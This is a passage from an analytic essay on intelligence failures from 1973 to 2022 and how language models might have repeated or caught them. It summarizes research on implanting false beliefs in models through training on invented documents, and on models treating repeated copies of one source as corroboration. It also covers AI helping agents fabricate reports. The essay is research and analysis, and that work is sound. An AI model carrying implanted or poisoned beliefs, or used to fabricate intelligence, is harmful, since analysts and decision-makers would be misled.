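However, a model that received only the finished review could not have recovered the five opinions, which the review omitted. At best it could have pointed out that paragraph 40 did not follow from the paragraphs before it. To report the dissent, it would have needed the analysts' own drafts and a rule that their estimates go to ministers unedited. The model would have taken its instructions from Zeira, who had just declined even to call in extra analysts. After the war, the commission recommended that estimates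 sent outside the directorate include conflicting views. The directorate could have done this without software, though software would make the reform harder to neglect.

The State Department memorandum shows that a written dissent may still go unheeded. Senior American officials had access to it for four months but relied on Israel's assurances. But Meir, unlike those officials, was responsible for Israel's defence. When Marwan's warning reached her on the morning of 6 October, Dayan wanted to call up only some of the reserves. She approved full mobilization at 9:25, less than five hours before the attack.

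## Whether a model would learn an organization's mistaken beliefs

In October 1973 the written estimates of Israel's military intelligence directorate still rested on the conception, though most of its specialists on Egypt and Syria expected war. A language model used by the directorate could have learned the conception only from text. That text could have been public writing used in pretraining, the directorate's own reports used in further training, or documents an analyst supplied with a question.

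A mistake is easier to notice if it comes from a supplied document than if the model learned it in training. An analyst can reread the document, or remove it and ask again. A belief learned in training is stored in the model's parameters, and the model can draw on it without citing a source.

### Public text that repeats a belief

If many articles in the pretraining text say that Egypt cannot fight without better aircraft, the model becomes more likely to say so too. Most of those articles may derive from one official briefing, but training on each reworded version still adjusts the model's parameters. Repetition can therefore make a model dependent on a single source before anyone asks it a question.

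Governments already influence models in this way. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that link government control of the media to models' answers through the training data. When asked the same questions in both languages, commercial models were more positive about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. That difference could have other causes, so this comparison alone would not prove that state media produced it.

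The team ran those audits in 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later gave newer models the first half of phrases that state media had circulated, and they completed the phrases substantially more often than the older models had. Newer models are evidently still absorbing this material, though a model can memorize a slogan without endorsing it.

A belief that officials promote probably influences a model most in languages that few other people write in. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. In English, the share of state media pages that came from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

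### Training on an agency's own reports

An agency can also continue training a finished model on the agency's archive, as in pretraining. Analysts then question the model without attaching any reports. In March 2026 the US defence department was discussing plans to let companies train military models on classified data, according to The Decoder. Until then, models could read such data but not learn from it.

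In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly this kind of training can implant a false belief. Researchers here use "belief" mainly to mean that a model behaves as if a claim were true. The team chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news events to a wrong law of gravity. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented it as fact. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, using that claim's documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

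One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had only memorized this would still repeat it when asked about cakes, so the tests also included tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models generally applied their false claims in these tasks too.

Most of the implanted beliefs survived direct challenges. They weakened only slightly when the researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and to answer from common sense. Most also withstood four rounds of argument with a second model. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well.

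The variety of the training documents mattered more than their apparent authority. Training on paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for related tasks. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed had little effect. An intelligence service restates its assumptions in daily summaries, annual estimates and briefings, so its archive could have the variety that led the implanted beliefs to affect related tasks.

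The false beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A directorate that issued ten reports a day would write 10,000 in under three years. But not every report would repeat the conception, and a real archive also contains evidence against it. The invented documents all supported the false claim, so the experiment is closest to an archive with the dissent removed.

Examining the model's internals might not have exposed the mistake either. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. The strictest version caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The conception, which had begun as an accurate report, was very plausible.

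### Documents supplied with the question

If an analyst attaches an old estimate to a question, or a search program retrieves it, the model may cite the estimate as its source. An analyst who reads "according to the supplied estimate" then knows which document to check. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the instructions given to a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the ordinary model's answers agreed with a false fact, they almost always cited the prompt as the source.

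Training can remove this habit. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by the fact it assumed. When they then supplied new false facts, the model used them as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. When challenged, it still gave them up more readily than models trained on a single fact did. An agency that trained its model to write in the confident style of a finished estimate might accidentally train out the attributions.

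### When evidence contradicts training

A model that had learned the conception would still have read the warnings of October 1973. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether models rely on what they learned in training or on a passage that contradicts it. In a 2021 study, models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 study, models followed the passage about 96% of the time.

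*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. The 2021 team swapped names in existing text, which left clues that something was wrong, while the 2024 team used fluent new text. Jeripity Venkata then gave five newer models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, each with a sentence that stated a wrong answer. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence. The last column comes from a set of 100 questions.

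| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The instruction made the largest difference. All five models followed the document's sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document, but the three commercial models nearly always ignored that sentence when told to use their own knowledge. An officer who chose the wrong instruction could therefore have made a model repeat a cover story or disregard a true warning.

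The models were also less likely to change their answers about well-known facts. After giving its own answer, Claude changed it on 95% of the most obscure questions but only 72% of the most famous. A mistaken belief would probably have been harder to correct if thousands of reports had repeated it than if only a few had mentioned it.

These figures probably overstate how much a warning would have changed a model's conclusion in 1973. The models had known the right answer to only 40% to 62% of the questions, so the false sentences often had no correct answer to override. The false sentences also stated the opposing answer outright, whereas a report that Soviet families were leaving Cairo did not state that Egypt would attack. A model could have accepted the report but found another explanation for it, as Israeli analysts did with the Syrian deployment.

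An intelligence file also contains documents that contradict each other. In earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews, models preferred the passage that agreed with what they had learned. Zlotnick described the same error in human analysts.

Engineers might try to correct this by altering the parts of a model that favour memory over documents. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which those parts switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, so the correction might stop working.

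A model can also deny news it has not looked up. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, ChatGPT said the capture had not happened, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Old training data does not fully explain the error, because ChatGPT's answers to such questions were not consistently out of date.

### Whether a second model would catch the mistake

A second opinion from another company's model helps an agency only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

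Choosing better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are easy to mistake for the right one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's rate of agreement with the rate that other models' mistakes on the same questions would predict.

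Forecasting questions resemble intelligence estimates more than legal questions do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 questions from a forecasting site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act as a single oracle.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spiro defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, the errors of two people who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of 0.75. The models did share a bias, but they overestimated the chance that events would happen, which is the opposite of the directorate's mistake. Across five topics, the pattern of their bias resembled that of human forecasters before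 ChatGPT. This fits the idea that the models learned the bias from people, but five topics are too few to establish it.

Shared training would have made agreement between models less reassuring. If three models had answered "no war" because all had learned the same conception, analysts should have treated their answers as one piece of evidence, like three reports from the same informant.

### Dissent in the training text

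Public text could also have protected a model against the conception, because it contains dissent, rival theories and the history of past surprises as well as official opinion. Training text up to September 1973 would have included accounts of Barbarossa, the Ardennes and Cuba, and of Japan's 1941 attack on a much stronger United States.

An analyst could have asked such a model to explain the evidence first on the assumption that Sadat wanted to defeat Israel, then that he wanted only to force negotiations, and then that he was bluffing. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that good models can do something similar, since the commercial models gave either the document's answer or their own, depending on the instruction.

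Asking the same question in Hebrew, Arabic and Russian might also have helped, because any differences between the answers would have shown the analyst an assumption worth checking. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that such differences grow when models search state media aimed at foreign readers. But the comparison could not have shown which answer was right, and in October 1973 the Egyptian press was helping to pass off the build-up as an exercise.

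This protection would probably have been weaker after further training on the directorate's reports. The models in Slocum and colleagues' study mostly kept their false beliefs when told to reason from first principles. The study did not include prompts to argue from a rival theory, which might have worked better. The alternatives would also have helped only if someone had wanted them and passed them on.

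Israeli military intelligence now has a unit whose job is to challenge accepted assessments. Israel's Channel 12 reported that the unit's head issued four warnings in the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023.

### The conception about Hamas

Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel in that attack. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that Israeli leaders had believed Hamas was content to govern Gaza and could not mount a large assault. Hamas had encouraged this belief by reacting timidly when Israel fought another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024) points out.

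Military intelligence had good evidence against the belief. More than a year before the attack, it had obtained a 40-page Hamas plan, code-named Jericho Wall, to attack on a holiday or sabbath. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that Hamas was rehearsing with large forces. "This is a plan designed to start a war", she wrote. A senior officer answered that it sounded imaginary. Six hours before the attack, intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. They had done this in earlier exercises, so officials assumed this was another exercise.

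Israel relied heavily on technology to warn it of an attack. It had spent $1.5 billion on a border wall with sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, which in theory reduced the number of soldiers needed there. The Jericho Wall plan called for drones to disable the cameras and communications before the assault.

The conception also affected what intelligence Israel collected. In 2021 intelligence officials cut the number of Unit 8200 staff working on Gaza and paused collection there at night and on weekends. The unit later stopped intercepting Hamas's handheld radios, which it considered a waste of effort. The army closed the unit that monitored Arabic social media. When a human source warned of an attack, the domestic security service assumed that more intelligence would arrive if the threat was real. Allied staffs had made a similar assumption about Ultra in 1944, but by 2023 Israel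 had itself shut down some of the channels that could have supplied that intelligence.

A new data system may have made matters worse. According to a journalist's account of Unit 8200's classified review, which Wagner cites, the system pooled intelligence for analysts to search. It replaced the practice of sending assessments to senior officers, so analysts had to know what to look for. One junior analyst did not know the service's term for data about the pattern of communications, and missed important signals. Wagner cautions that the public evidence comes almost entirely from the press and includes leaks that may have been selected to blame the military.

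In both accounts, people held the mistaken belief about Hamas, and technology affected what information they collected and saw. A language model could have matched Hamas's drills to the Jericho Wall plan, but the officer in Unit 8200 had already done that. A model that only answered questions would have had the same weakness as the pooled data.

A conception can also exaggerate a threat. In Small Wars Journal in July 2026, Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force general, argued that the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 was based on such a conception. In his account, Israel treated Iran's weapons and allied militias as parts of a single plan to destroy it, and neglected evidence that the weapons were mainly for deterrence. He calls the findings on 2026 provisional because the documents are not yet available.

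### The greatest danger in 1973

Further training a model on Israeli military intelligence's own reports would probably have been the most dangerous route in 1973. This is an inference, because the evidence comes from invented facts and no experiment described here used a real intelligence archive.

A model could have learned from public text the belief that the Arab states were too weak to fight. The historian and politician Shlomo Ben-Ami, whom Nizamis quotes, wrote that politicians had encouraged a "national mood of complacency" that spread to the army. But the precise conditions for an Egyptian attack came from Ashraf Marwan's secret information, and a model would have learned them in far more detail from the directorate's reports.

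The documents supplied to a model would have been the more likely cause of a wrong answer on any given day. A model asked to summarize the review of 5 October would very probably have repeated its conclusion that war was unlikely. But an analyst could have corrected this within minutes by removing the old estimates and supplying only the raw reports.

Removing documents would not have erased what a model had already learned from the archive. The model could have repeated Marwan's original conditions without naming him, making it harder to notice that he had since reported a change. Tests on past events would also have been misleading. The directorate had correctly predicted no war in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, so a model that had learned the directorate's conception would have scored well on all three. Even the analysts who expected war might have received an apparently independent answer that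 contradicted them.

Much would have depended on whether the training included raw reports and analysts' drafts or only finished estimates. The directorate could have kept a copy of the model without the extra training and given both versions the raw reports from October. If only the trained version called war unlikely, its answer would have come from the directorate's old estimates.

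## Curveball and Iraq's supposed biological weapons, 1999 to 2003

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States invaded Iraq six weeks later, and investigators found no such laboratories. Most of the evidence for them had come from one Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American officials had met only once.

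In 2002 American intelligence agencies warned their government with "high confidence" of a danger that did not exist, whereas Israeli intelligence in 1973 had told its government that a real danger was unlikely. The rest of this section relies mainly on the 2005 report of the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the American failure.

Curveball's story was a private fabrication, not a strategic deception in the sense used here. The CIA came to think he had lied to gain permanent asylum. It found no evidence that anyone had directed him, including the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. But he succeeded because his story fitted what his audience already believed, as Magruder's principle describes.

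### From a German debriefing to the UN

American analysts had underestimated Iraq's biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to do so again. After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, reliable information became scarce. In a 1999 estimate, the analysts judged that Iraq was "probably continuing work to develop and produce" biological agents.

Curveball came to the Americans' attention early in 2000. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for the weapons after the invasion, he said that Iraq had built seven mobile production units at six sites and that three had begun making biological agents. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of US defence intelligence that handled human sources. In the Los Angeles Times, Drogin and Goetz identify the service as Germany's BND.

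Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 of Curveball's reports. It did not try to check him, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and thought validating a source was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible.

The intelligence agencies' wording became firmer although the source stayed the same. In December 2000 an intelligence report said that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. The joint estimate of October 2002 said that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources.

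There were three other human sources, with one report each:

- Another asylum seeker said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable production facilities. He took this back in October 2003.
- A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator.
- A further source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The commission found that his report was problematic too.

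The known fabricator's claims still appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech. Defense HUMINT had never withdrawn his report or attached the fabrication notice to it, so analysts had to remember that the notice existed. They began using the report again in July 2002. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended both of the final meetings to check the speech, but did not realize that the passage was based on the fabricator's claims.

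In a memorandum of 20 December 2002, the CIA said that American contractors had confirmed and replicated Curveball's design, adding "it works". Leitenberg, an arms control expert, traced this claim and, FAS reports, concluded that nobody had built a replica and that only drawings existed. Even a working replica could have shown only that the design was feasible, and a chemical engineer could invent a feasible design.

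### The doubts and where they stopped

Many people had reason to doubt Curveball before the speech:

| Date | Doubt | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The one American official who met him thought he had a hangover, and heard him speak excellent English although the Germans had said he spoke none | The official told CIA colleagues informally. An email reached supervisors on 4 February 2003 |
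| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | CIA operations officers told the agency's biological weapons analysts, but nobody told analysts outside the CIA |
| 2001 | Photographs showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used | CIA analysts set the photographs aside |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service found some of his behaviour typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his reporting | CIA analysts still trusted his technical detail |
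| Autumn 2002 | A German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator | The division chief says he told three CIA offices |
| January 2003 | A CIA station abroad reported that the Germans could not verify his information | CIA headquarters |

The division chief at first thought the lunch conversation was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. Zhukov and Timoshenko had made a similar assumption about Stalin in 1941.

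On 19 December 2002, one of the division chief's subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and played down the objections in his summary.

The division chief says he then warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, who answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also says he mentioned problems with the German reporting to the director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and Tenet denies that they discussed Curveball. The commission found no evidence that the agency's leaders passed any doubts to Powell. It also noticed that the criticism became milder when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the agency.

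The Germans' role is also hard to establish. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. But according to the commission, he claimed to have been present during a production run when an accident killed 12 workers. The BND officials also had an interest in blaming Washington. Their service had refused the CIA direct access to Curveball while officially standing by him, and its representative had warned at the lunch that the BND would deny the doubts he expressed there if pressed.

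Analysts' suspicion of Iraq did as much harm as their trust in Curveball. They speculated that the wall in the photographs was a temporary structure put up to fool them. In one memorandum, the CIA argued that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the units were well hidden. Heuer had warned in 1981 that analysts who suspect deception begin by discarding the evidence that does not fit their preconceptions.

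A failed search cannot make the thing sought more likely to exist. As with the lack of warning from Ultra in 1944, the likelihood ratio is at most 1. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding real laboratories, the ratio for finding none was 0.7, which is weak evidence that there were none.

### One source counted as several

Suppose an analyst gives the mobile laboratories odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, and then reads four reports, each three times as probable if the laboratories exist as if they do not. If the reports are independent:

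1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/4, a probability of about 95%

If all four come from one source and add nothing to each other, they count once:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of about 43%

With almost 100 reports, even a tiny error in weighing each one is enough to make an analyst overconfident. An analyst who judged each report to be only 1.05 times as likely if the laboratories existed as if they didn't, and multiplied these ratios as though the reports were independent, would become 97% confident that the laboratories existed.

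Reports can also be partly dependent, for instance if two witnesses heard the same rumour. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for measurements whose errors follow the bell curve. If the errors of *k* reports have a correlation of ρ, the reports are worth this many independent ones:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Applied roughly to the four reports above, it gives:

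| Correlation | Independent reports they are worth | Probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.0 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 59% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 43% |

The 2002 file had four human sources, so it did not depend on one source alone. But one was a known fabricator whom analysts should have excluded, leaving three. If Curveball's problems and the thin single reports from the other two sources reduced each ratio from 3 to 1.5, the probability would be about 46%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the evidence fell far short of supporting "high confidence".

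In 1944 the British made false reports from many agents agree by controlling the agents from one committee. Curveball needed no accomplices, because the intelligence agencies themselves spread his account over dozens of reports and then cited him as one of several sources.

### What an automated check would have needed

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on AI agents that keep long-term records, defines "false corroboration" as treating several records from one upstream source as independent agreement. It proposes tracing each record to its original sources and counting two records as independent only if they share none. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that does this kind of tracing before a system changes its conclusions.

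Software of this kind would have needed three things from the American record in 2002:

| Information | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifiers | Analysts knew which reports came from Curveball | Finished papers had no electronic link to their sources, and a report did not always make its source obvious |
| Chain of transmission | Analysts knew that the reports came through a foreign service and Defense HUMINT | The CIA was still asking for transcripts of the questions and answers on 24 January 2003 |
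| Recorded doubts | The fabrication notice, and messages about Curveball inside the CIA | The notice had no link to the report, other agencies could not see the messages, and the German warning came over lunch |

Even with these gaps, a simple program could have matched the fabrication notice to the source's earlier report, provided both carried the same identifier. It could also have printed "about 100 reports from one man, three from others" beside the estimate's claim of multiple sources. Without any new intelligence, the division chief could then have learned in October how much depended on Curveball. By his own account, he found out only when he saw Powell's draft speech.

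Without identifiers, a program would have had to compare the texts, which works badly when somebody has reworded them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a standard text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited news articles to their originals but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second method, which checked the later article for names and figures missing from the earlier one, caught 91% of those rewrites. It recognized only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details.

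After the invasion, analysts interviewed Curveball's supervisors and family and learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. These were the most damaging facts about him, and no American file had contained them, so a check in 2002 could have shown how little the agencies had verified but could not have proved that he was lying.

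### Whether models count copies as confirmation

A model given the reports without their history might well have made the same mistake. Metales and colleagues asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, after showing them one or more news reports of each claim. Because the people were invented, the models had no other knowledge to draw on. These are the shares of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

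| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reworded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share a source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The note had little effect on the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. Three copies from one source should count as much as a single report, which the model accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it rejected every claim, including the true ones. A warning that all the reports came from one man could likewise have led a model to dismiss a truthful agent.

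Breaking one account into pieces has a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words from a single document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text moved the models 10 to 33 percentage points further towards the answer it supported. Defense HUMINT distributed Curveball's debriefings as separate reports, which could have inflated his influence on a model.

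Paraphrases of one document can sway a model more than several different documents do. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions. The models changed their answers in 70% to 77% of cases when they saw several paraphrases of one document, and in 63% to 68% when they saw the same number of different documents. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. Repetition had less effect when the models also saw documents on the other side, which is a reason to put the photographs of the wall in the same file as Curveball's reports.

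Official labels also influence models. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals, but that repeating the less credible source could reverse this preference. Curveball's account had both advantages because it arrived many times under the name of a US defence agency. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives a report, even when nothing authenticates that origin. The October estimate called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. A model would probably have read the word more broadly, as Powell's staff could have.

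There is some contrary evidence. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found that duplicates and paraphrases did not significantly improve small models' answers to questions about fictional events, while documents of different kinds did. But those documents all supported the correct answer, so the experiment did not test whether repeating a false claim makes a model treat it as true.

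Developers can reduce the problem with further training. Schuster and colleagues cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% this way, and *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains models to keep their estimates stable when a message only relays old evidence.

Leading models can already do the arithmetic if someone tells them how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from one source depended on each other. At one level of dependence, three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as 1.70 independent ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them that weight. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse. It counted three reports as 2.9 when they were in effect copies and should have counted as one.

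An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku handle copied reports, but it made Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. An agency should test such a rule on its own model before adopting it.

Intelligence files don't give the correlation between two informants, so these results do not show that a leading model would have judged Curveball correctly. The rest of this paragraph is inference. Given only the reports that Defense HUMINT distributed, a model would probably have accepted that Iraq had mobile laboratories, as the analysts did. If a leading model had also known that one man had supplied nearly all of the reports and that the Americans could not question him, it would probably have written that Iraq "may have" such laboratories. With the CIA's internal messages as well, it would very likely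 have advised Powell to leave the laboratories out of his speech.

A model would not have concluded that Iraq had no biological weapons. Iraq had made them before 1991 and lied about them until 1995, so a sensible reader would have kept that possibility open. A model could also have pointed out that the estimate was based on a loaded question. A 2023 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argued that analysts had asked what evidence there was that Iraq had such weapons, when they should have asked how confident they were. The article expressed the hope that AI tools would reveal when conclusions were based on earlier ones without the original caveats, as happened between December 2000 and October 2002.

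### AI for fabricators and for checking sources

Curveball invented his story without a language model, but a fabricator today would have more help, according to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, warns that agents may already be using AI to invent intelligence, though the article gives no actual case.

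An agent could generate plausible new reports by giving a model the names of colleagues, the structure of an office and the agent's own past reports. Running the model on a private computer would reduce the risk of discovery. Few people have the skill to keep up a false identity through repeated questioning, and Mulligan expects AI to make doing so easier. AI could also forge photographs and documents, which once usually required an intelligence service's help.

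This would make consistent technical detail, which CIA analysts found most convincing about Curveball, weaker evidence that a source is genuine. If 90% of genuine sources but only 30% of fabricators can provide such detail, it has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 20% probability that the source is genuine to 43%. If AI lets 80% of fabricators provide it, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the probability rises only to 22%.

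Mulligan also proposes using AI to check sources. Drones could watch whether agents work where they claim and meet the people they say they meet. An AI system could hold the first conversation with "walk-ins", people who arrive uninvited to offer information. Most of them are fabricators, hostile plants or otherwise of no use. Mulligan cites a model that used faces and eye movements to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy, but expects it to do worse outside the laboratory.

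The size of the drop in accuracy would matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 walk-ins include 50 genuine sources. A system that classified both genuine sources and the rest with 98% accuracy would pass 49 of the genuine sources and 19 of the others. At 80% accuracy, it would pass only 40 of the genuine sources and 190 of the others. The agency would still have to investigate everyone who passed. A source who sincerely believed a false rumour might also pass, since the system looks for signs of lying.

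None of these tools would have helped much while the Germans kept the Americans away from Curveball. Mulligan argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI fills electronic channels with false material, because an agent may know, for example, which of a government's telephone calls are real. But meeting a source in person is a limited safeguard. The Germans questioned Curveball repeatedly and were still unsure whether he was telling the truth. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain how the trailers had got past the wall in the photographs.

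## Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on three fronts before dawn on 24 February 2022. The American and British governments had been warning of a large attack since the previous autumn. The leaders of France, Germany and Ukraine had seen some of the same intelligence, but most of them doubted that President Vladimir Putin would invade.

A week before the invasion, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, described the expected attack to the UN Security Council, where Colin Powell had described laboratories that Iraq did not have 19 years earlier. Blinken acknowledged that past errors had led some people to question American intelligence. His warning was correct, but American officials also thought Russia might take Kyiv within days, and the attack on the city failed.

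### Who expected what

Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, reconstructs the American side of the crisis. In mid-October 2021, President Biden's advisers gave him an assessment drawn from intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images. It covered Russia's operational plans as well as its forces. They expected an attack on several fronts that winter, and British intelligence agreed. These are some of the positions that leaders and officials took over the next four months:

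| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 October | Leaders of France, Germany and Italy | An invasion was implausible |
| 2 November | Volodymyr Zelensky, president of Ukraine | The American warning was too vague |
| Mid-November | French and German officials at NATO | Russia had too few troops there to occupy Ukraine easily |
| 20 November | Kyrylo Budanov, head of Ukrainian military intelligence | Russia would attack in January or February |
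| Late January | Bruno Kahl, head of German foreign intelligence | Russia was ready to attack but had not decided to |
| 11 February | Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser | An invasion could begin "any day now" |
| 18 February | Biden | An attack would come within days |

Jones relies heavily on interviews that American officials gave after events had proved them right, which makes it easy to overstate how certain Washington was. William Burns, the director of the CIA, recalled leaving Moscow in early November convinced that Putin had decided to attack. But according to The Intercept (2022), the CIA concluded in classified reports in December and January that Putin had not yet committed himself, and the American agencies became convinced only in February. In late January, then, the CIA and Kahl agreed that Putin had not made a final decision, and differed more about what he was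 likely to decide.

### How Russia hid its intentions

Russia could not hide more than 150,000 troops from commercial satellites, so it gave innocent reasons for their presence. It held a large exercise with Belarus in September 2021, and some of the units stayed behind. On 7 December Putin told Biden that the troops near Ukraine were there for defence, because NATO was expanding eastwards. In mid-February Russia announced that units were returning to their bases. On 16 February American officials said that the force had recently grown by perhaps 7,000, and NATO's secretary-general said he saw no de-escalation on the ground.

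The Russians also kept the plan from their own army. American analysts were puzzled to find that field commanders had not received the war plans and that arriving troops did not realize they might soon be fighting. German soldiers in 1941 and Egyptian soldiers in 1973 had been equally unaware.

These measures failed with Washington and London because both governments could check Russia's public statements against secret sources. The Americans had penetrated the upper levels of Russia's political and military leadership. The announced withdrawal was unlikely to reassure anyone who had seen the invasion plan and could track the units in satellite images.

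Most of the doubters thought Putin was massing troops to frighten Ukraine and win concessions, much as Stalin had thought Hitler was doing in 1941. They did not need to believe the Russian cover stories. Russia had only to keep their existing belief alive, in line with Magruder's principle. A bluff was very believable, which suited the Russian concept of *maskirovka*. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, quote a definition of *maskirovka* as presenting "a believable falsehood to conceal the truth".

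The theory that Russia was bluffing had better support in one respect than the similar theory about Germany in 1941. Germany never stated any demands, but Russia did, and it continued to negotiate. An analyst who had learned from 1941 to wait for demands would have found them in 2022 and become more confident, wrongly, that Russia was bluffing.

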